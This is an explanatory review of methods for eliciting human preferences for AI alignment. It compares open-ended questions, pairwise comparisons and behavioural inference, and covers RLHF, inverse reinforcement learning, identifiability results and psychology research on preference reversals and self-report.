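# Eliciting human preferences for AI alignment: open-ended questions and structured methods compared

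## What eliciting preferences means and which methods are compared

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers or values. Economists, pollsters and psychologists did it long before AI researchers. In AI, it is part of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with the intentions and values of the people they serve. It matters more as these systems go beyond answering questions to booking, buying and applying for things on someone's behalf.

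A system that acts for a person can learn what they want by asking open-ended questions, which they answer in their own words. It can also use a structured method with fixed answer options. Examples are rating scales, closed questions and pairwise comparisons (choosing the better of two options). Or it can ask nothing and infer their preferences from a record of what they have done.

Suppose a person tells the AI assistant that manages their calendar and job search, "I want a calmer life and more time with my family." The statement is easy to understand, but the assistant can't tell from it whether to accept a meeting on Thursday at five or how to answer a recruiter about a job that pays more and involves some travel.

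### What a short request leaves out

An AI system can act against its user's wishes without having aims of its own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may choose a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Soares raised a similar concern about superintelligent machines in *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 technical report. Such a machine would do what its program specifies, and the specification might match human intentions poorly.

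*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. It compares the first and last wording of requests that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope of the question (such as the period or the population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer. The 176 figure is a poor guide to requests in general, because the study had only three participants and sampled only requests they had reworded. The study is more useful for showing that people supplied the missing preference once they had seen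 an answer without it.

Wen and colleagues then deliberately removed such details from test questions. The agents had trouble noticing the gaps, and when they did notice, they often filled them in from their training without asking. Their reports served the original questions less well, but the citations still held up, so a reader who checked only the sources would have found nothing wrong.

A missing constraint is harder to catch than a missing goal. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower when the goal was vague or missing than when they had full instructions. When a constraint was vague or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73. Part of the drop in compliance is built into the test, since agents can't reliably follow a rule they weren't given. If the assistant with the calendar doesn't know what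 kind of job to look for, it gets stuck and the person notices. But if it doesn't know that the person never wants to work Sundays again, it delivers a shortlist that looks finished and includes Sunday work.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, distinguishes several things behind a request. Immediate desires are the outcome the person is asking for, which the model should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the motives behind the request. Background desiderata are standards the person holds but might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed presumably wants the program to stay in the same programming language but wouldn't think to say so. Asking questions therefore can't be relied on to reveal everything a person wants, though Anthropic does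 want the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision to the company's equivalent document in October 2026, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. OpenAI also warns of the opposite error, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In one of OpenAI's examples, similar to the assistant with the job search, a model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them (Infobae, 2026, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano*, a Spanish-language news report). OpenAI admits that its models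 do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

Allowing a system to ask questions does not make it good at asking them, either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models on recommending items from a catalogue. All of them did well when given the user's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to elicit them in conversation. One likely reason, described in *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark of AI agents working with users, is that people hold back some preferences, have only half formed others, and discover a few only when the conversation brings up the relevant facts.

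### Preferences, goals and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". By that standard, "I want a calmer life" is not a preference yet, because it leaves out what the calmer life is being compared with and how much salary the person would give up for it.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose distinguishing the three. Values are general and abstract, and people use them to form goals and judge possibilities. Goals are the form values take in a particular context. Preferences are priorities between options, based on goals and values. For example, calm and family are values, "find a job without weekend work" is a goal,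 and choosing a four-day job over a better-paid five-day one expresses a preference. It is easier to get from values to preferences than to infer values from preferences. A stranger who saw the assistant searching for four-day jobs could not tell whether the person wanted time with their children or time to start a second business.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to preference data in general because an ordering of options doesn't show why someone holds it. It also criticizes free text, because a paragraph about someone's values doesn't specify what values are or how they fit together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an AI assistant should therefore follow the norms of a good assistant instead of treating preferences as its target.

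An assistant can act on a person's ordering of options without knowing the reasons behind it, as long as the ordering covers the options that actually come up. This is enough for choosing between familiar meeting slots, but it works badly when the situation changes. Someone who took a job with a four-day week because their daughter was small may want something else when she leaves home, and the assistant could anticipate that only if it knew the reason.

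### Words, choices and behaviour

A stated preference is what a person says they want, while a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. The distinction is not always clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, whereas Ellis and Huang treat choices between lotteries as revealed preferences, in an experiment where those choices could affect the participant's bonus. In the ordinary sense of the words, picking an option is a choice and so reveals something, though perhaps less when the choice has no consequences.

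In theory, either words or choices could be the better source of information about preferences. Ellis and Huang point out that words can in principle be as precise as anyone likes, while a limited number of choices typically fits many different preferences. But people may be bad at finding the words, and the literature that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed tends to support this concern. It suggests that people struggle to put preferences into explicit statements or numbers, cannot mentally compare enough scenarios to cover what might happen, and have difficulty expressing values without concrete examples.

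Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, usually their choices, ratings or behaviour. The two most discussed techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of responses that people rated highly or picked over others, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person would have to want for their behaviour to make sense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that both rest on the assumption that people act to roughly maximise a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers.

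### Two axes for sorting the methods

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) classifies elicitation methods in two ways. A method is passive if the person supplies everything at once, and interactive if each query depends on their earlier answers. It is example-based if the person judges particular cases, and free-form if they can say whatever they like.

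| | Example-based | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Labelled examples | Prompting |
| Interactive | Active learning | AI-led questioning |

With labelled examples, the person marks cases, such as news articles they would or would not read, and a model learns from the marks. Li and colleagues also put ratings of AI responses and pairwise comparisons in this category, so it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. A record of past behaviour seems to fit there too, although nobody asked the person to label anything. With prompting, the person writes a description of what they want and the model works from that.

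In active learning, the system repeatedly picks the case whose label would be most informative from a pool of unlabelled cases, then gets that label. In AI-led questioning, which Li and colleagues call generative active task elicitation, a language model writes each new question based on the conversation so far. It may invent a case for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open-ended one.

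The running example shows why interaction might help. Someone who says they enjoy tennis articles might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. A few articles they liked would not show whether they also enjoy tennis satire. Labels and descriptions both leave gaps, and only an interactive method can ask questions to find them.

Interaction costs effort, though, and Li and colleagues build that into their measure of a good method:

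α × (match between the model's predictions and the person's judgments) − β × (effort the person spends)

The weights α and β set how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth. β is presumably large for someone who complains of having no time.

Whether a method is interactive or passive is separate from whether it is open-ended or structured. An AI interviewer that asks only yes-or-no questions is interactive and structured, while a survey with an empty text box is passive and open-ended. Comparing an AI interviewer's open questions with a fixed set of examples therefore changes two things at once, and any gain could come from the follow-up questions as much as from the freedom to answer in words.

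### One wish, put to three methods

An assistant might ask an open question, such as what a calm week would look like. The person might answer, "I'd be home for dinner most nights, and I wouldn't dread Sunday evening." The assistant now knows that dinner at home and Sunday evenings matter to the person, and it probably wouldn't have put Sunday evenings on a list of options. It still doesn't know how much salary the person would give up for a dinner at home, or how many nights "most" means.

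Pairwise choices between job offers are good for measuring trade-offs. If a person would give up 10% of their pay to finish at four, but not 25%, the assistant learns that the early finish is worth between 10% and 25% of their pay to them. It learns nothing about Sunday evenings, because none of the offers mentioned them. It also can't tell whether the person wants to finish early because of their children or the traffic.

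The calendar shows that the person accepted nine of the last ten evening meetings. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act effectively to get what they want. On that assumption, this person likes evening meetings. Perhaps they do, or perhaps a manager schedules the meetings and refusing would have consequences. The calendar has details that no interview would produce, down to which weekends stayed free, but it records the life the person has just asked to leave.

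### Reliability and validity

Any of these methods can be unreliable, invalid, or both. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

The calendar resembles that scale, because repeating the same analysis on the same entries gives the same apparent fondness for evening meetings. The open question has the other weakness, since a person who wants to resign during a bad week might settle for fewer meetings if asked after a holiday. Researchers usually check for this with test-retest agreement, the share of questions to which a person gives the same answer on a later occasion. A different answer may mean that the question was poor or that the person changed their mind, and the percentage alone cannot separate the two.

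Validity is harder to check because there is no independent, correct measure of what a person wants. The usual substitute is to test how well a method predicts held-out choices, which are choices the person made but the method hasn't seen. Li and colleagues did a version of this. Each participant spent up to five minutes with one method, then the participant and the model judged the same new cases, and the researchers measured how closely the two agreed. That seems a sensible test for taste in news articles, but it can mislead when someone wants a calmer life. If the held-out choices are next month's replies to meeting invitations, an assistant that simply copied the old calendar would score very well, even though it would accept the meeting on Thursday at five.

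## What choices and behaviour can reveal in theory

Value learning assumes that people roughly maximise a reward function, and most preference training uses the same formula for "roughly". Suppose the assistant shows its user two job offers, A and B, worth rA and rB to them. The user then picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here exp is the exponential function and b measures how consistently the person picks what they value more. If the offers are worth the same, the probability of choosing A is 50%. When b is 1, it rises to 73% if A is worth 1 more and 88% if A is worth 2 more. If A is worth 1 more, the probability is 95% at b = 3 but only 52% at b = 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry model with b added. AI researchers describe someone who chooses this way as noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they make mistakes, but mostly when the options are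 close in value.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Researchers use the formula in reverse, to infer the r values from people's choices. If people pick A over B in 70 of 100 comparisons, then at b = 1 the difference rA − rB must be the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, which is 0.85. If they also pick B over C in 60 of 100, rB − rC must be 0.41. Adding the two gives rA − rC = 1.25, so the formula predicts that people will pick A over C 78% of the time. If they do so only half the time, no three values of r fit all the results, and the fitted values can only approximate them.

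The formula also doesn't distinguish one person who wavers from a group of people who disagree. Seventy choices of A out of 100 could come from 70 people who firmly prefer A and 30 who firmly prefer B.

Nearly every AI response is new, so developers can't keep a list with a number for each one. Instead they train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a request and a response and outputs a score. For each recorded comparison, they calculate the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person made, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network scored the two responses equally, the penalty is 0.69. If it scored the preferred one higher by 2, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scored it lower by 2, the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty as small as possible, so its worst mistakes have the most influence. *Deep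 Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a version that runs in a loop, in which the system produces behaviour, people compare pairs of short segments of it, and the reward model updates on their answers while the system trains to get higher scores from the model.

Training a system to produce whatever scores highest can turn a majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated people who preferred an answer showing a cognitive bias, such as overconfidence, three times out of four. By the formula, that split gives the biased answer a lead of 1.10 at b = 1. A language model trained on the resulting scores gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training, although a quarter of the labels had favoured it. Similarly, if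 a user works late on 70% of evenings that look the same to an assistant, an assistant that maximises the preference it has learned will book late work on all of them.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Each decision in a calendar affects the next, so the decisions can't be treated as separate comparisons. Staying late on Monday, for example, may finish a report and free up Tuesday. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced inverse reinforcement learning for such linked decisions, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. The set-up consists of situations, the actions available in each, the consequences of each action, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9 today.

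Inferring a person's reward function can be more useful than copying their behaviour. Ng and Russell thought that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a full list of what to do in every situation, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. A reward function can also carry over to new circumstances. A copy of someone's calendar is little use after they change jobs, but knowing how much they value dinner at home still helps.

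Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later researchers instead used a noisy model, in which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value.

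*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes how to fit that model. The algorithm starts with guessed weights on features such as "evening at work", calculates how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the result with the record. If the calendar shows 14 late evenings out of 20 and the current weights predict 10, the algorithm raises the weight on working late. It repeats this until the counts match.

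### A machine that knows it is uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning directly for a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to want that person to have coffee, not to want coffee itself. Second, someone who just makes their coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask what an unfamiliar button does, but the standard method doesn't allow for any of this.

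Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and treats each human action as evidence about which is right.

In one of their examples, the players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any mix. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.48, a slight preference for staples. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that began with every θ equally likely would conclude only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human values the two about equally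 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving as if no robot were there is not, in general, the human's best policy. Designers should therefore expect people to act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. The user might decline Thursday's meeting partly to teach the assistant a preference, and an analysis that took the refusal at face value would overestimate how much they dislike that meeting. An uncertain robot also has a reason to ask questions, and can choose the one it expects to learn most from.

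The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game makes two demanding assumptions, that the human knows their reward from the start and that the robot has an account of how the human's actions depend on it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game that also does not require the human to be rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning how to get what they want, whereas earlier work on modelling people's errors had mostly treated their way of acting as fixed.

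### The same record, opposite values

Suppose the calendar shows that the user worked late on 14 of the last 20 evenings, or 70%. The choice formula then gives a reward difference of 0.85/b in favour of working late, so the size of the difference depends on b.

| Assumed b | Reward difference in favour of working late | What the record then means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | The person values working late and usually acts on it |
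| 0.5 | 1.69 | They value it twice as much but choose less consistently |
| −1 | −0.85 | They would rather be at home and usually fail to leave |

The record rules out only b = 0, which would predict 50% whatever the person wanted. More data, such as 700 late evenings out of 1,000, would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow down b any further, because b and the reward difference appear in the formula only as a product, and infinitely many pairs of values give a product of 0.85.

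The size of b often doesn't matter, because halving it doubles every reward difference and leaves the order of the options unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a wrong positive value of b also doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks whole courses of action. This assumes that one b applies throughout. If the user chooses carefully in the morning (b = 2) and carelessly when tired (b = 0.5), a 70% preference means a reward difference of 0.42 in the morning and 1.69 when tired, but a method with a single b would treat them as equal.

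The sign of b matters far more. A negative b seems implausible across someone's whole life, but it is believable for a single kind of decision. Many people find it hard to say no to a manager, or sit down at six to answer one more email and are still working at eight. The usual definitions require b to be positive, so they rule out this explanation whatever the user's calendar shows. An assistant built on them would infer that its user likes working late.

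### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out the perverse reading. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly those actions whatever the person wants.

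Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, some absurd explanations of the 14 late evenings are close to the simplest possible. One is that the user wants nothing and is simply built to act this way. Another is that they wanted to do exactly what they did on each of the 20 evenings, and did it. A program for either needs only the record itself and a few lines of code, and no explanation that reproduces the record can be much shorter.

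A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include facts about human weakness that the record doesn't contain. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a faithful planner would need to include many such details. They argue that sensible explanations are longer, but present this as a conjecture.

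The other half of the result, which is firmer, is that a preference for simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair gives a person who wants the opposite and also pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. The first and last rows of the table are related in this way. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short, because a language could be designed to give the right answer a very short name.

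Observing a person in more situations reduces other kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but it may not reduce this one, because a planner can be wrong in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. People constantly judge one another's irrationality and often agree. They take this as a sign that humans already share such assumptions. A learner that starts with good assumptions can still learn a great deal from behaviour, but it can't get those assumptions from behaviour alone.

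### What stays open when the choice model is right

Suppose b is positive and known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions would still be indistinguishable with unlimited data. Imagine two people who discount at 0.9 per step. One doesn't care about being in the office. The other gains 9 on arriving and loses 10 on leaving one step later. After discounting, the loss is also 9, so it cancels the gain and the two people behave identically. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that in the standard model, behaviour identifies the reward only up to adjustments of this kind. Economists and machine learning researchers each have a convention for picking one reward function from the set, but the convention provides no evidence that the chosen function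 is the person's own.

In theory, pairwise comparisons do better. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments of behaviour of any length, and choose with the noise in the formula, then unlimited answers determine the reward of everything that can happen. The noise helps because the frequency of each choice shows how far apart the options are, while someone who always picks the better offer reveals only their order. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, C is 2.94 behind A and B only 0.85. The result depends on noise of exactly this shape and on repeated answers to the same question, and experiments have to establish how people's answers really vary. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data that are ambiguous in different ways leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, which is a formal argument for both asking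 people and watching them.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if the assistant plans for the same circumstances it learned in. It becomes a problem when the consequences of actions change, as they do when a person changes jobs. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward may then be almost unconstrained wherever the new consequences differ from the old.

The record of a person's choices can also leave out facts that explain them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an inferred reward can absorb a person's constraints and beliefs. For example, if a manager scheduled someone's evening meetings, the inferred reward could include a preference for evening meetings that the person may not have.

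### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Every choice model is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice, it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

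In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate find that a small error in the assumed discount rate may cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The example of the two office workers shows why. Gaining 9 and then losing 10 cancels out at a discount rate of 0.9. At 0.95 the loss counts as 9.5, so each visit to the office leaves the second worker 0.5 worse off. If the gain and the loss are both 100 times larger, they still cancel out at 0.9, but at 0.95 each visit leaves the worker 50 worse off. The behaviour of someone who discounts at 0.9 therefore doesn't limit how large this hidden part of their reward could be.

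Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard choice models, any error, however small, in the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of a person's actions can produce an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This is worrying because published estimates of people's discount rates vary a lot, and many psychologists think people don't discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines that case.

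Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too found a bad worst case. They imagine a person who follows the assumed model almost exactly, except that one narrow band of actions becomes vastly more likely if the person has one unusual set of tastes. If the data fall in that band, an observer who doesn't know about the exception can get the reward badly wrong. But the researchers consider such a person contrived, and they prove that under a smoothness condition the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that once an option loses appeal as some reward rises, it doesn't regain that appeal as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improved.

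The researchers tested this with simulated short-sighted agents and with recordings of 10 people playing a moon-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model of the players became more accurate, the inferred reward moved steadily closer to the true one.

The two results address different questions because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. In the moon-landing game, the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Working out how much pay an early finish is worth to someone is a similar task, and a decent choice model may be good enough for it. Inferring a person's priorities from their calendar is much closer to the case Skalse and Abate worry about. Getting the sign of b wrong also causes a large error. For someone who prefers working late by 0.85, b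 = 1 predicts that they work late 70% of the time and b = −1 predicts 30%.

### Testing the assumptions and putting them into words

Assumptions about how people err can be partly tested. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated agents with various kinds of irrationality and found that treating them all as noisily rational made inferences about their preferences much worse. In many cases, though, knowing the type of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, gave much better results even when its assumed strength was wrong. Learning people's errors from data instead of assuming them is harder. Skalse and Abate report that an attempt in 2019 ran into significant practical difficulties.

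Horter and colleagues, who trained a model on mostly biased labels, also tried a remedy. For each comparison, a second language model estimated how likely it was that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and the researchers lowered b accordingly. The trained model then gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time instead of 1.7%. The improvement was more than 80 percentage points for biases the second model detected with over 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point for those where it did little better than guessing. The researchers could treat certain answers to these questions as correct, but there is no answer key for whether someone should have gone home at six. Horter and colleagues also mention the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people said they preferred.

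*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noisy model can account for any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening, so it would fit the calendar perfectly even if it were wrong about the user. Testing the model requires a case where the person's preference is already clear. For example, the assistant could offer the same job at two salaries, and if the user took the higher one 19 times out of 20, b would be positive for choices of that kind. This still relies on the normative assumption that the user wants more money, though few people would dispute it. The result also wouldn't show that b is positive when the user makes a choice at six in the evening with the manager at the door.

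A user's statements can help distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. Suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to value late evenings or to regret them. Even 1,000 evenings of calendar data would not change those odds, because both readings predict that 70% of evenings will be late. Then the user says, "I want more time with my family." If 80% of people who regret their late evenings would say this, and 20% of people who value them would, the odds become four to one in favour of regret.

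It did so only because of the assumed 80% and 20%. Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A person who always says the opposite of what they mean would fit the evidence just as well. If people say they miss their family out of politeness, however they feel about their evenings, the odds stay even. Still, most people have more practice judging how far to believe someone who says this than guessing the sign of b from a calendar. Both calculations also assume that the user had a settled reward for late evenings before anyone asked, and many psychologists doubt that people generally do.

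## Whether people have settled preferences to report

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that count against the idea that people have settled preferences to report. Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences while answering the question. He compares these preferences to the third umpire's pitches in a story from Tversky and Thaler, in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as they look, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until somebody calls them.

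Slovic writes about decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. A wish for "a calmer life and more time with my family" clearly involves decisions of this kind.

Theories of rational choice assume that the way someone asks about a preference doesn't change the answer, which economists and psychologists call procedure invariance. Weight has this property, since a parcel that outweighs another on a pan balance also weighs more on a kitchen scale.

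### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested whether people show the same preferences when they bid on gambles as when they choose between them. The study paired safe bets with long shots that had about the same average gain. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95 per play. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

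In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students later priced it below the long shot they had turned down. The students rated their preferences just as strong when they contradicted themselves as when they didn't, so these were not cases of near-indifference.

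Two more experiments varied the conditions. In one, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. In the other, 14 students got long individual instructions, answered everything three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
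|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what would happen if each student had one true preference order and sometimes made mistakes. No version of the model fitted the data, and the closest one predicted that the two kinds of contradiction would be equally common.

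This is a problem for the choice formula, which allows for noise but gives each option a single value. At b = 1, fitting the formula to the choices in the first experiment gives the safe bet a value 0.04 higher than the long shot's. Fitting it to the same students' prices, with the higher price counted as the choice, gives the long shot a value 2.03 higher. Choosing and pricing are both structured methods, and more data from either would make its estimate more precise but would not reconcile the two.

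Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. The long shot's $16 prize therefore pulls its price up. A direct choice between bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. One student told the researchers that the long shot's worth changed when there was nothing to compare it with.

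Contradictory answers can cost money. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times but finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would end each round with no bet and 150 fewer points. Of the 11 students the researchers interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how they could lose points this way. Two refused to change, saying that their original answers reflected how they felt.

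### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Slovic describes other researchers' attempts to get rid of preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the long shot. The economists Grether and Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier work, including that psychologists had run it. They designed a study to discredit the finding for economics, but the reversals remained. Others raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate of reversals in one study but didn't eliminate them. Economists did eliminate them in experimental markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

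That last result shows that people can become consistent, but not that they were discovering a preference order they already had. It may also not apply to decisions such as choosing a career, which few people make repeatedly.

Preference reversals also occur without gambling. In one study, most people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet most put a higher cash price on the $2,500. When people chose between two highway safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and the most important consideration gives them a good one. Someone asked to choose between family and salary might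 therefore pick family, then name a surprisingly small pay rise as fair compensation for a lost evening.

Slovic quotes the advice that survey designers should work as architects building a defensible answer, not as archaeologists digging for one that already exists. On this view, an AI assistant that interviews its user would be helping to build the preference it acts on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, there is no way to distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want.

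### What people know about their own reasons

Asking users to explain contradictory answers may not help an assistant much. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people often answer questions like "Why did you take that job?" without any access to the real causes of their choices.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when asked. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Asked why, they almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known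 brand.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people report what influenced them, they work out what plausibly would have, much as an outsider would. In a study that supports this, students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without it. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact. The scene had the same impact on the students who read it without the description, but they also predicted that including it would have increased the impact.

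Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also accept that people report an influence correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, objects to a common reading of the stocking study, arguing that failing to identify what caused a decision is different from failing to observe oneself making it.

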